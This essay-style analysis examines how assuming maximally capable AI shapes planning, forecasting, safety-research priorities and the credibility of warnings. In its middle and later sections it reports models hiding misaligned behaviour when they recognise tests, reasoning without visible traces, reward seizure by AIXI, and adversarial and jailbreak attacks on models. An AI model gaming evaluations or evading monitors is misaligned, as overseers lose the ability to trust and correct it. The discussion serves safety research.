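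However, the reply compares a measure that prevents extinction with one that protects hospitals, and many other uses of the money would also reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an AI so capable that only isolation would help, and isolation would work 80% of the time. Isolation would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points. Suppose also that a less capable AI poses a 2% risk of extinction, and that better monitoring, for the same price, would prevent a tenth of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. Monitoring would be two and a half times as good however much we value humanity, because L multiplies both sides. To defend isolation, we would have to argue about p and e again.

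Effectiveness probably falls as the assumed capability rises. Against an AI with no limits, every barrier has an effectiveness of zero, and zero times any finite loss is zero. Making L infinite doesn't help, because every measure with the slightest chance of working would then be infinitely valuable, and we could no longer say which to adopt first. A large L also magnifies any harm the precaution does. If news of the isolation programme made a rival country hurry, and this raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the programme would do more harm than good.

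Diminishing returns limit the reply further. If the loss is again $1 billion, p is 10%, and each $10 million spent on isolation averts 80% of the remaining loss, then the first $10 million is worth $80 million, the second $16 million and the third $3.2 million. The government should therefore spend $10 million on isolation before paying for the hospital repairs, which are worth $54 million. If the loss were a thousand times larger, that amount would rise fivefold, to $50 million, because a sixth $10 million would be worth only about $26 million.

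That result depends on returns falling quickly. If each instalment averted only a tenth of the remaining loss, fifty of them would take priority over the repairs. Nobody knows how fast the returns on AI safety work diminish, and early research may even make later research more productive. The prospect of extinction is a good reason to spend much more on preventing it, but planners still have to decide which kinds of AI to prepare for.

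### How cautious assumptions multiply

Planners usually estimate p or L in parts. They might estimate how fast an AI works, how many copies of it run and how much money it can raise, then multiply the answers. If they lean towards caution in every estimate, the result can be far more cautious than they intended.

Suppose the estimate is the product of five independent factors, each lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the logarithms all have the same standard deviation, σ, then each factor's 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so a planner who sets all five at the 95th percentile ends up 5 × 1.645σ, or about 8.22σ, above the median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × σ, or about 2.24σ. The planner's figure is therefore about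 3.68 standard deviations above the median, close to the 99.99th percentile. A planner who wanted a one in twenty chance of underestimating would instead have a chance of about one in 8,500.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this "creeping safety" and points out that its size depends on the number of factors, how uncertain they are and which percentile the analyst starts from. It also depends on whether the factors are independent. Factors that rise and fall together compound less, and if they moved together perfectly, the product would stay at the 95th percentile. An AI that is unusually good at research is probably also good at making money, so the effect on a capability assumption is likely to be milder than in the example.

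The best-known account of how conservative assumptions affect public decisions is Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), which examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators estimated cancer risks. They noted that if an analyst multiplies five independent factors and sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, experts tried two possible values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. Standard EPA practice would have picked the highest.

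This would matter less if analysts exaggerated every risk by the same amount, because the ranking of risks would stay the same. But they exaggerate poorly understood risks the most, because those leave the most room for cautious guesses. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, one twice as dangerous as the other. If analysts overestimate the more dangerous one by a factor of two and the milder one by a factor of ten, the milder one looks two and a half times as dangerous as the other, and regulators control the wrong substance. AI risk is very poorly understood, so planners who assume the worst at every step may rank it above better-measured dangers partly because they know less about it.

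Their main case is leaded petrol. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead. It estimated that this would leave 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous lead levels and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would contain more benzene, which causes cancer. But the EPA had estimated the two dangers differently. For benzene, analysts took studies of workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million and extrapolated in a straight line down to a few parts per billion. For lead, they counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near everyday exposure, and they estimated adult deaths only for white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from that group.

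The lopsided comparison could have blocked the lead rule, which shows how caution can distort a choice. The rule survived because even the cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancer cases a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions overall.

A cautious estimate can also lead someone to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose a person must be exposed to one of two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Anyone who goes by the worst case will choose A, although B's expected risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, half of A's.

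Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value instead. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, policymakers should work with about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious figure but nearly twice the most likely one. If people dread cancer more than other deaths, policymakers should give more weight to preventing it without changing the estimated risk. For AI, this means including the particular dread of extinction in L. A planner who treats highly capable AI as certain includes it in p instead, and can easily count it twice.

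*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, written by one member of a National Academies expert committee, gives a good defence of caution. A traveller who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late doesn't want a best estimate of the journey time. On this view, the public doesn't want a best estimate of a health risk either, because unnecessary deaths are worse than unnecessary spending. But the same arithmetic can account for that difference by giving deaths more weight, just as the traveller can allow for the cost of a missed flight without assuming that the road is always jammed.

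The committee member also made a mathematical point that weakens the complaint about compounding. When uncertainty is very wide, a few huge values pull the average far above the median. If an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 25 in either direction, its average is almost as high as its 95th percentile. Multiplying five such estimates, each set at its 95th percentile, gives less than twice the true average of the product, although the chance that the real value is higher is still only one in 8,500. If each estimate were uncertain only by a factor of two, the result would be about 90 times the average. People's uncertainty about AI may well be very wide, in which case an extreme-looking assumption could be close to the average. That average would then depend almost entirely on rare outcomes that nobody has observed.

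Even regulators who want to be cautious have reason to check whether their cautious assumptions compound. The EPA openly set a limit on the cancer risk that could remain after it cleaned up a polluted site, and it allowed 5 to 10% of the people exposed to exceed that limit. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the agency's instructions then had analysts combine cautious assumptions, which led to much stricter cleanups than this policy required and added a safety margin the EPA had not chosen.

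Cautious assumptions are useful as a first screen. *Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU* describes how analysts often begin with something like the worst case. If a product passes, they can stop, and if it fails, they collect better data before concluding that it is dangerous. Planners could use maximal AI capability the same way. A cheap plan that works even under that assumption needs no further estimate, while a plan that fails needs a better estimate of how capable the AI is likely to be.

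### Worst cases on both sides

The security expert Bruce Schneier attacked this kind of planning more broadly in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), which is mainly about terrorism. His first complaint was that imagining the worst and acting as if it were certain is "only half of the cost-benefit equation". It counts what might go wrong but leaves out what the precaution costs and what people give up for it. In the example, this amounts to setting p at 100% and ignoring the hospitals.

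He also complained that worst-case thinking requires opponents to prove that a nightmare is impossible, and that it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. Worst-case thinking can also support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of power and collapse. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a similar argument about the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without proof of likely harm. It argues that the principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. The worst result of building AI may be extinction, but the worst result of not building it may also be terrible, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

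People tend to notice only one of these two dangers. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) found that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far too much about approving a harmful drug compared with failing to approve a useful one, partly to avoid blame. Patients who die for lack of a drug are harder to see than patients whom a drug kills. Overestimating AI can likewise seem harmless because the harm it causes is harder to see.

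Schneier's objection is decisive against anyone who treats the worst case as certain. It has less force against someone who has estimated p, weighed the harms of overestimating and underestimating, and still decided to prepare for highly capable AI. Schneier also assumed that the scenarios he discussed were improbable, which is what people dispute about AI. And he thought that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. By that rule, developers should have to justify building far more capable AI.

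### Whether the probabilities mean anything

This arithmetic needs a value for p, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate it for extinction caused by AI. They recognise three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to AI causing human extinction has happened. The second is to use a reliable physical model, as astronomers do for asteroid risk, but there is no such model of technological progress or of how people will govern AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

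These judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. In the $1 billion example, if p is 0.38%, the government shouldn't isolate its computers at all. At 3%, isolation is worth buying, but only after the hospital repairs. At 12%, it should come first.

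Checking forecasters' records doesn't help much in finding out whether they overestimate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Reliably telling which forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts by one standard scoring method and around a trillion by another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

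Narayanan and Kapoor made a later version of this argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called catastrophic misalignment (an AI acting on goals its makers never intended) a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. In nuclear war, by contrast, they said the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that forecasts of nuclear war rest on judgement too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The reply concedes that AI is harder to forecast but calls this a difference of degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves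 worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can model precisely either.

The AI Futures Project also cites early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic, while others thought such a forecast needed too many unproven assumptions. Those who waited for firmer evidence were wrong. But a single successful forecast chosen afterwards is weak evidence, and the group also mentions a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. The 2020 forecasters also had daily case counts to extrapolate. People can extrapolate AI capability in a similar way, but they have no count of how often highly capable AI turns against its makers.

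The group's better point is that not knowing how dangerous something is gives us no reason to act as though it were safe. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection, asking how they could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, but for some decisions, such as whether to isolate the computers, no option suits everyone.

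Decision rules that don't use probabilities, such as maximin and minimax regret, don't favour the sceptics either. In the original example, both lead to isolation. To avoid that result, a sceptic has to exclude highly capable AI from the situations worth considering, which takes more confidence than calling it unlikely.

A rough estimate of p is often enough if planners work out the break-even probability first. If isolating the computers cost $100,000, the break-even would be about 0.01%, and the median expert and the median forecaster would both support doing it, even though their estimates of the danger differ eightfold. If it costs $10 million and the hospitals need the same money, the break-even is 6.75%, which falls in the middle of the range of experts' estimates, so the government will have to judge how capable AI is likely to become.

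## Effects on the choice of safety research

Safety researchers face the same kind of choice as the government in the last example, but they usually have no prices to compare. A researcher who assumes an AI with no limits will look for proofs and complete explanations, because anything less might fail, while one thinking about the AI of the next two years will build monitors and test them on current models. Few people can do either kind of work, so each person who takes up one leaves fewer for the other.

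### Studying agents with unlimited computing power

For years, researchers at MIRI studied agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) with unlimited computing power, an approach they called unbounded analysis. They didn't expect anyone to build such an agent. They argued that people who can't describe how to solve a problem even with an infinitely fast computer don't yet understand the problem, so a faster computer won't help them.

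Their main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in arithmetic follows from the last, while nothing in a chess position determines what the opponent will do next. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every legal sequence of moves. The search is finite because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, after programmers had added new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the decision.

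Shannon saw what Poe had missed, and he didn't need a fast computer to see it. Another 47 years of work remained, and Shannon began it in the same paper by turning to shorter searches that judge a position by counting the pieces. The example is a good argument for starting with the unlimited case, but a weaker one for staying there.

In AI safety, the best-known unlimited agent is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so it favours simple explanations. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because the calculation would never end. But its exact definition proved useful when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, because nobody could answer that they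 had meant something else.

MIRI's own main example was the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals and would in turn build successors that keep them, like identical tiles across a floor. An agent could check its successor by simulating it exactly, but only if the agent were larger than the successor. Each generation would then be weaker than the last, whereas the worry is about AI that makes itself stronger. The researchers therefore had their agents prove theorems about their successors. But a result by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of logic can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that approves only successors it can prove trustworthy will therefore tend to approve only successors with a weaker logic than its own. This obstacle may apply to self-improvement in general, or only to agents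 that reason by proof and never by probability.

Defenders of unbounded analysis acknowledge that it can go wrong in several ways. Researchers can't run the code, so they may never notice mistakes that a crash would have exposed. They can also assume away the hard part of a problem, as exact simulation does, or hide it in an undefined term. A paper that was easy to write is a warning sign of either of these last two mistakes. AIXI shows how an undefined term could hide a problem. Its definition completely separates the agent from the world, so AIXI can't consider the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head. A researcher could add a term to the formula for "the effects of damage to the agent", but the formula would only appear complete unless somebody could say how to calculate that term.

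The research produced little. Researchers worked on tiling agents for roughly nine years entirely on paper, and about a decade ago they still described their best solution as unsatisfactory. In December 2020, MIRI's leaders said that a newer programme, which began in 2017 and involved more engineering, had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI said that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and shifted its emphasis to policy and public communication. MIRI's complaint was that progress was too slow, not that it had asked the wrong questions about unlimited agents, but research is likely to be slow when nobody can test it.

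The history of machine learning also suggests that engineers can get past a problem without understanding it. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives an example in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Classical learning theory predicted that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but the networks worked, and theorists revised their assumptions afterwards. This is evidence against the view that theory would guide the development of AI. It is also a reason to want the theory, since developers can build very capable systems that nobody can explain.

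### A decade of small perturbations

Research on adversarial examples is a better test of how an assumption about the attacker affects a field, because the researchers specified what their attacker could do and measured the results. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. Interest grew rapidly when researchers found that they could make a very good image classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice.

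The standard attacker in this research receives a randomly chosen image x with its correct label and adds a small change δ to the pixels. One common limit on δ lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker looks for the permitted δ that maximises the model's error on x + δ, often with full knowledge of how the model works. So this attacker may know nearly everything about the model but can only make small changes to the image.

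Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty recent papers that used these rules, many of which presented their defences as improvements in security. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that people can't detect, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. (Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.)

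A defence against the standard attacker might still have been useful if it also stopped other attackers. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they let the attacker change the background freely while leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. They also tested an attacker that knew nothing about the model and simply drew a line across the image in a random direction. It typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

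Many of the defences also caused more mistakes on ordinary images, so an attacker who simply submitted unaltered images until one was misclassified would have succeeded more easily against the defended model. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model did better than the undefended one only if the standard attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a break-even probability, like the one for isolating the government's computers, and papers on defences rarely gave one.

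Later work showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. In some papers, the defence appeared to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This should not happen, because the stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can. It usually means that the researchers' simulated attack got stuck.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagreed with the rest. He had helped to introduce the cap on pixel changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. The best solutions did not, but he thought that work on small changes could still reveal how neural networks function and might help security later. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) supports him. Even where a model is more accurate than people, small changes can often reduce it to random guessing, which suggests that it makes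 decisions very differently from a person, and this is worth knowing even if nobody ever attacks the model. This argument did little to persuade the companies that were supposed to use the defences. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples, but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic" and had no tools for dealing with it.

Researchers have since moved on to language models, and many have dropped the cap on the attacker, who can now type anything and in some studies can also retrain the model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure. With no limit on the attacker, researchers have no agreed way to compare defences and can't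 search automatically for the worst attack. Human experts still find attacks that software misses. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade could pass without meaningful progress, and recommend that a paper either demonstrate an attack whose harm is clear or study a narrow problem that can be defined exactly.

Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view, that the field looks worse only because it now works on real security problems. This view has a lot of merit. People who attack a chatbot can type whatever they like, so a cap on their prompts would be as artificial as the cap on pixels. Newer models also seem to be harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they say the worst case has barely improved.

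Researchers could measure results against the capped attacker, but those results had little to do with security. The uncapped attacker is realistic but very hard to measure anything against. The earlier paper proposed basing the limits on what real attackers do. It praises a spam filter that other researchers designed after noticing that spammers were misspelling telltale words. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it worked against the tactics spammers used at the time.

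### Whether training is an adversary

Designers of spam filters certainly face attackers, but it is less clear that developers face any while training an AI. If they don't, alignment researchers have less reason to plan for the worst case.

Pope argues that training has no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none of them, because attackers switch to whatever still works. A training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will go on working 99% of the time, because the mathematics of training doesn't adapt to defeat it. As he put it in a later exchange, the laws that govern training are not "thinking back". He accepts that users attack finished models, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. But he thinks a method that could withstand every level of hostile intelligence is probably impossible, so researchers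 should aim for training that doesn't produce a hostile AI to begin with. (He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children.)

Shlegeris takes a position in between, since he regards a hostile AI as an opponent but training as a non-adversarial search. Pope's 99% is consistent with that view but more optimistic, so they disagree largely about what fraction of possible models are safe.

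Other critics reply that a search can find loopholes without any intent. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected the insect populations with the fewest adults. He might have expected the insects to breed less, and some populations did, but others matured more slowly, and some ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Each of these changes reduced the number of adults, so selection could favor any of them without anything working against Wade.

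Something similar can happen inside a neural network. *The Story So Far* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find the pattern of activity that represents cats in a model and penalise it during training. If the concept still helps the model score well, training will tend to store it in a different pattern. The penalty then falls to zero and the researchers' detector finds nothing, although the model uses the concept as much as before.

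The essay on superintelligence goes further. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing good programs and penalise every security flaw they spot. A program with a flaw too subtle for them to spot will get full marks, so training will reinforce whatever produced it. The better the AI is at learning, the more likely it is to learn to write such flaws, so the developers would be safer with a less capable AI. The essay argues that whenever a less capable AI would be safer, people should treat training as adversarial, even if the AI has no wish to harm them. One commenter objected that a false assumption can cause a disaster, as in a nuclear reactor, whether or not the system learns that it is false, and that an AI might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it.

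Pope's argument holds when failures are accidents that training doesn't reward, although the risk of a failure still grows with the number of models trained. If developers train a hundred models and each has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad model is about 63%. His argument fails when the flaw earns a higher score, as in the examples of the cat detector and the subtle security flaw. Developers can partly check which case applies, for instance by planting flaws in programs and counting how many their reviewers catch.

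The critics' arguments don't require an unlimited opponent. A training run tries a finite number of adjustments and can reinforce only behaviour that the model shows. A researcher who accepts all of these arguments should plan for a powerful search, but can still try to estimate how powerful it is.

### Where extra effort makes the most difference

Suppose that we knew how powerful the search was and how hard alignment would be. It would still not follow that researchers should work on the hardest case, because effort may achieve very little there. Shlegeris gives a simple model of this, in which the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If x is the amount of progress that researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem, the chance of success is

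p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope of this curve, p(1 − p), measures how much a little extra progress adds to the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%, so a little extra progress adds about 25 times as much at even odds as at either extreme. It adds only about 2.8 times as much at even odds as at 10%.

Researchers don't know which situation they are in, so they also have to consider how likely each one is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the problem is so hard that success is only 1% likely, and a 10% chance that it is moderate, with even odds of success. Progress that helps only in the hard case is worth 0.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.006. The same amount of progress in the moderate case is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, about four times as much. This person should therefore work on the moderate case despite being pessimistic. The hard case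 would have to be about 25 times as likely as the moderate one for the two to be equally good choices.

People who work only on the hardest case can answer that their results will help in easier cases too, as cryptographers' results do. In the model, the relative value of their work depends almost entirely on how much of it carries over. If the hard and moderate cases are equally likely and a tenth of the progress on the hard case carries over to the moderate one, work on the hard case is worth about 14% as much as direct work on the moderate case. If all of it carries over, the figure is 104%. Stronger encryption carries over almost perfectly, but the defence of digit images carried over very badly.

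Defenders of research on the hard case can also say that they are hoping for a breakthrough, while the slope measures only the effect of small steps. An advance big enough to raise the chance of success from 1% to 50% would raise a 50% chance to 99%, adding 49 percentage points in either case. A bigger advance would add more in the hard case. This is probably the best argument for a programme like MIRI's, which was looking for new foundations and would have gained little from small improvements. But the argument requires believing that a breakthrough of that size is reasonably likely, and nine years of work on tiling agents did not produce one.

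A commenter on Shlegeris's essay added that the best choice of research depends on what others are working on. If the whole field is already working on the moderate case, the next person may do more good elsewhere. The commenter also expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. Assuming an AI with no limits does this for barriers and monitors. Their chance of success is then zero however much effort goes into them, so extra work on them is useful only if it carries over to other cases.

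Nobody has measured the real curve. The general advice holds for most S-shaped curves because they are flat at both ends, but the factor of 25 depends on the exact formula. The model also represents progress as a single quantity, although a better monitor and a better theory of agents may not combine into one measure.

### Interpretability researchers change course

Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside neural networks, have recently made this choice. Many of them had hoped to explain how every piece of a network contributes to its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) classes such work, which it lists under "Reverse engineering", as aimed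 at the worst case. It estimates that this work occupied the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, compared with 30 to 60 for interpretability aimed at immediate practical problems. The ambitious version appeals to people who worry about very capable AI because a complete explanation would expose a hidden goal however well the AI concealed it, while a partial tool might miss it.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has put more of its effort into research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The company needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and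 to catch such behaviour as it happens. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

The team gave up the requirement that a method explain everything before anyone relies on it. It changed course partly because models had become more capable, and it still doesn't assume that AI will be weak. If the most dangerous systems arrive within a couple of years, a complete explanation that takes ten years will come too late to help with them, and in the logistic model, work on it would add almost nothing.

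Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, and its account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is good evidence of what researchers gain. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. It scored its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the original activity, and the scores improved, but nobody could say what a better score was good for. The team learned far more by testing the method on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

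Google DeepMind also describes a success at Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising them. Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the work invested in them. The team fixed a test that was giving false reassurance, even though they were far from understanding the whole model.

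The discoveries the teams give up are harder to see, because nobody will make them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It also warns that tools which translate a model's internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but its team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

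Practical tasks can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly thinks "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such cases but fail against a model that deceives people strategically. Assuming a more capable AI is most useful here and has the fewest drawbacks. Researchers can keep working on current models while asking how a cleverer model might get past each tool.

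Google DeepMind wants the ambitious work to continue as one approach among several, and neither team says it was worthless. The survey's figures suggest that it was by far the largest approach in interpretability in 2025, so moving some people out of it was probably right. If many other groups follow the two companies, the ambitious work could become neglected, and the next researcher might then do more good by going back to it.

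## What false alarms cost in credibility

The interpretability teams could change course without persuading anyone outside their companies, but a warning is useful only if other people believe it. If planners assume maximal AI capability and tell governments and the public to prepare for it, fewer people may listen to their next warning if that capability doesn't arrive.

Critics say that people who warn about AI "cry wolf". In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly calls for help against a wolf that he knows isn't there, and when a wolf does come, nobody believes him. People now use the phrase for three different things: lying about a danger, as the boy did; honestly warning of an unlikely danger that then doesn't happen; and warning of a danger that hasn't happened yet but still could.

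Only the liar matches the fable. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of a wolf expects no wolf nineteen times out of twenty, so one quiet night doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. And when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, he gave himself until 2043. Nobody can fairly call that a false alarm yet. (Someone who warns of disaster and never gives a date can't be caught out at all, which is a good reason to give such warnings less weight.)

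A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the fuss had been unnecessary.

### The shepherd and his neighbours

Even an honest shepherd should raise many false alarms. Suppose each household loses 1 unit, perhaps a night's sleep, by answering an alarm, and that answering always saves the sheep. The shepherd would lose 100 units in an attack, so he should call for help whenever the chance of one is above 1%. When the chance is close to that threshold, about 99 in 100 of his alarms will be false. His neighbours own fewer sheep and would each lose only 10 units, so they should turn out only when the chance is above 10%. At a 5% chance, they should stay in bed even though the shepherd is right to call.

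People who disagree about AI may be in this position, with neither side dishonest or foolish. A researcher who thinks a pause in AI development would do little harm will want one even if the danger is fairly unlikely. A company that would go bankrupt during a pause will want much higher odds of danger before supporting one, even if it agrees about how bad the outcome would be.

The conflict is worse if the shepherd only ever shouts "wolf". Suppose he raises 100 alarms, 80 when the chance of an attack is 3% and 20 when it is 30%. On average, 8.4 alarms will be real. Neighbours who can't tell the alarms apart would lose 100 by answering them all and save only 84, so they should ignore every one, including the 20 serious ones.

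If the shepherd states the probability each time, his neighbours can answer only those 20 calls. This costs them 20 and saves them 60, and it saves him 600. They still won't come for free on the 3% nights, but he could pay them 1 a night to come. They would then gain a little, and he would give up 2 (1 in payment and 1 in lost sleep) to avoid an average loss of 3.

If warnings always rest on a maximal assumption, people can't use them to tell how likely the danger is. A shepherd who treats every attack as certain gives the same warning when the chance is 3% as when it is 30%, so his neighbours can only judge him by how often his warnings prove right overall. An adviser who always assumes that AI has no limits would have given the same warning about the chatbots of 2020 as about the models of late 2026, and nobody could have learned from it that the danger had grown. Yudkowsky's omnipotence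 test avoids this problem because an engineer can design for an omnipotent AI privately, without issuing warnings that might lose people's trust.

Stating a probability doesn't help if listeners ignore the number. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) describes villagers who treat a 5% chance as a prediction that a wolf will come, dismiss the boy as an alarmist when none appears, and stop taking precautions just before one does. If each night's chance really is 5% and the nights are independent, the probability of ten quiet nights in a row is about 60%, and of twenty, about 36%. The probability doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th quiet night, or the 299th if the warning is of a 1% chance. The villagers gave up on the boy far too early to tell whether his forecasts were accurate.

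A shepherd whose neighbours react like this has a reason to stay silent. Suppose they would come tonight, when the chance of an attack is 5%. Calling them would save him 5 on average and lose him 1, a net gain of 4. But suppose he also expects to need them on a later night, when the chance is 50%, and a false alarm tonight would make them 10 percentage points less likely to come. His expected loss from that is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 100, or 4.75, which is more than 4, so he should not call. If a false alarm would make them only 2 points less likely to come, the expected loss is 0.95 and he should call. His decision therefore depends on how much trust a false alarm destroys, which researchers have tried to measure.

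### Experiments and tornado warnings

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested something close to the shepherd model in a laboratory. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Each student saw either the chance of a loss, advice on whether to pay, both or neither. When the precaution cost 75 tokens, students without a forecast usually took the risk, so advice to pay worked as an alarm.

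Students who saw the probability paid on 88% of the rounds that called for it, compared with 62% for those who saw only the advice and 82% for those who saw both. False alarms made all three groups less likely to heed later alarms, especially the students who never saw a probability. However, advice alone worked slightly better when it told students to carry on as usual. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained to some students how they had calculated the advice, but this was a poor substitute for showing them the probability.

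*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used a game in which students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads to freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 20%. When the computer used that threshold, 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 30% cut this to 60% but did not significantly change how often the students followed the advice. Showing them the probability of frost did make a difference. This supports stating probabilities, though the students were dealing with large probabilities and small sums, and a 1% chance of catastrophe may be harder to communicate.

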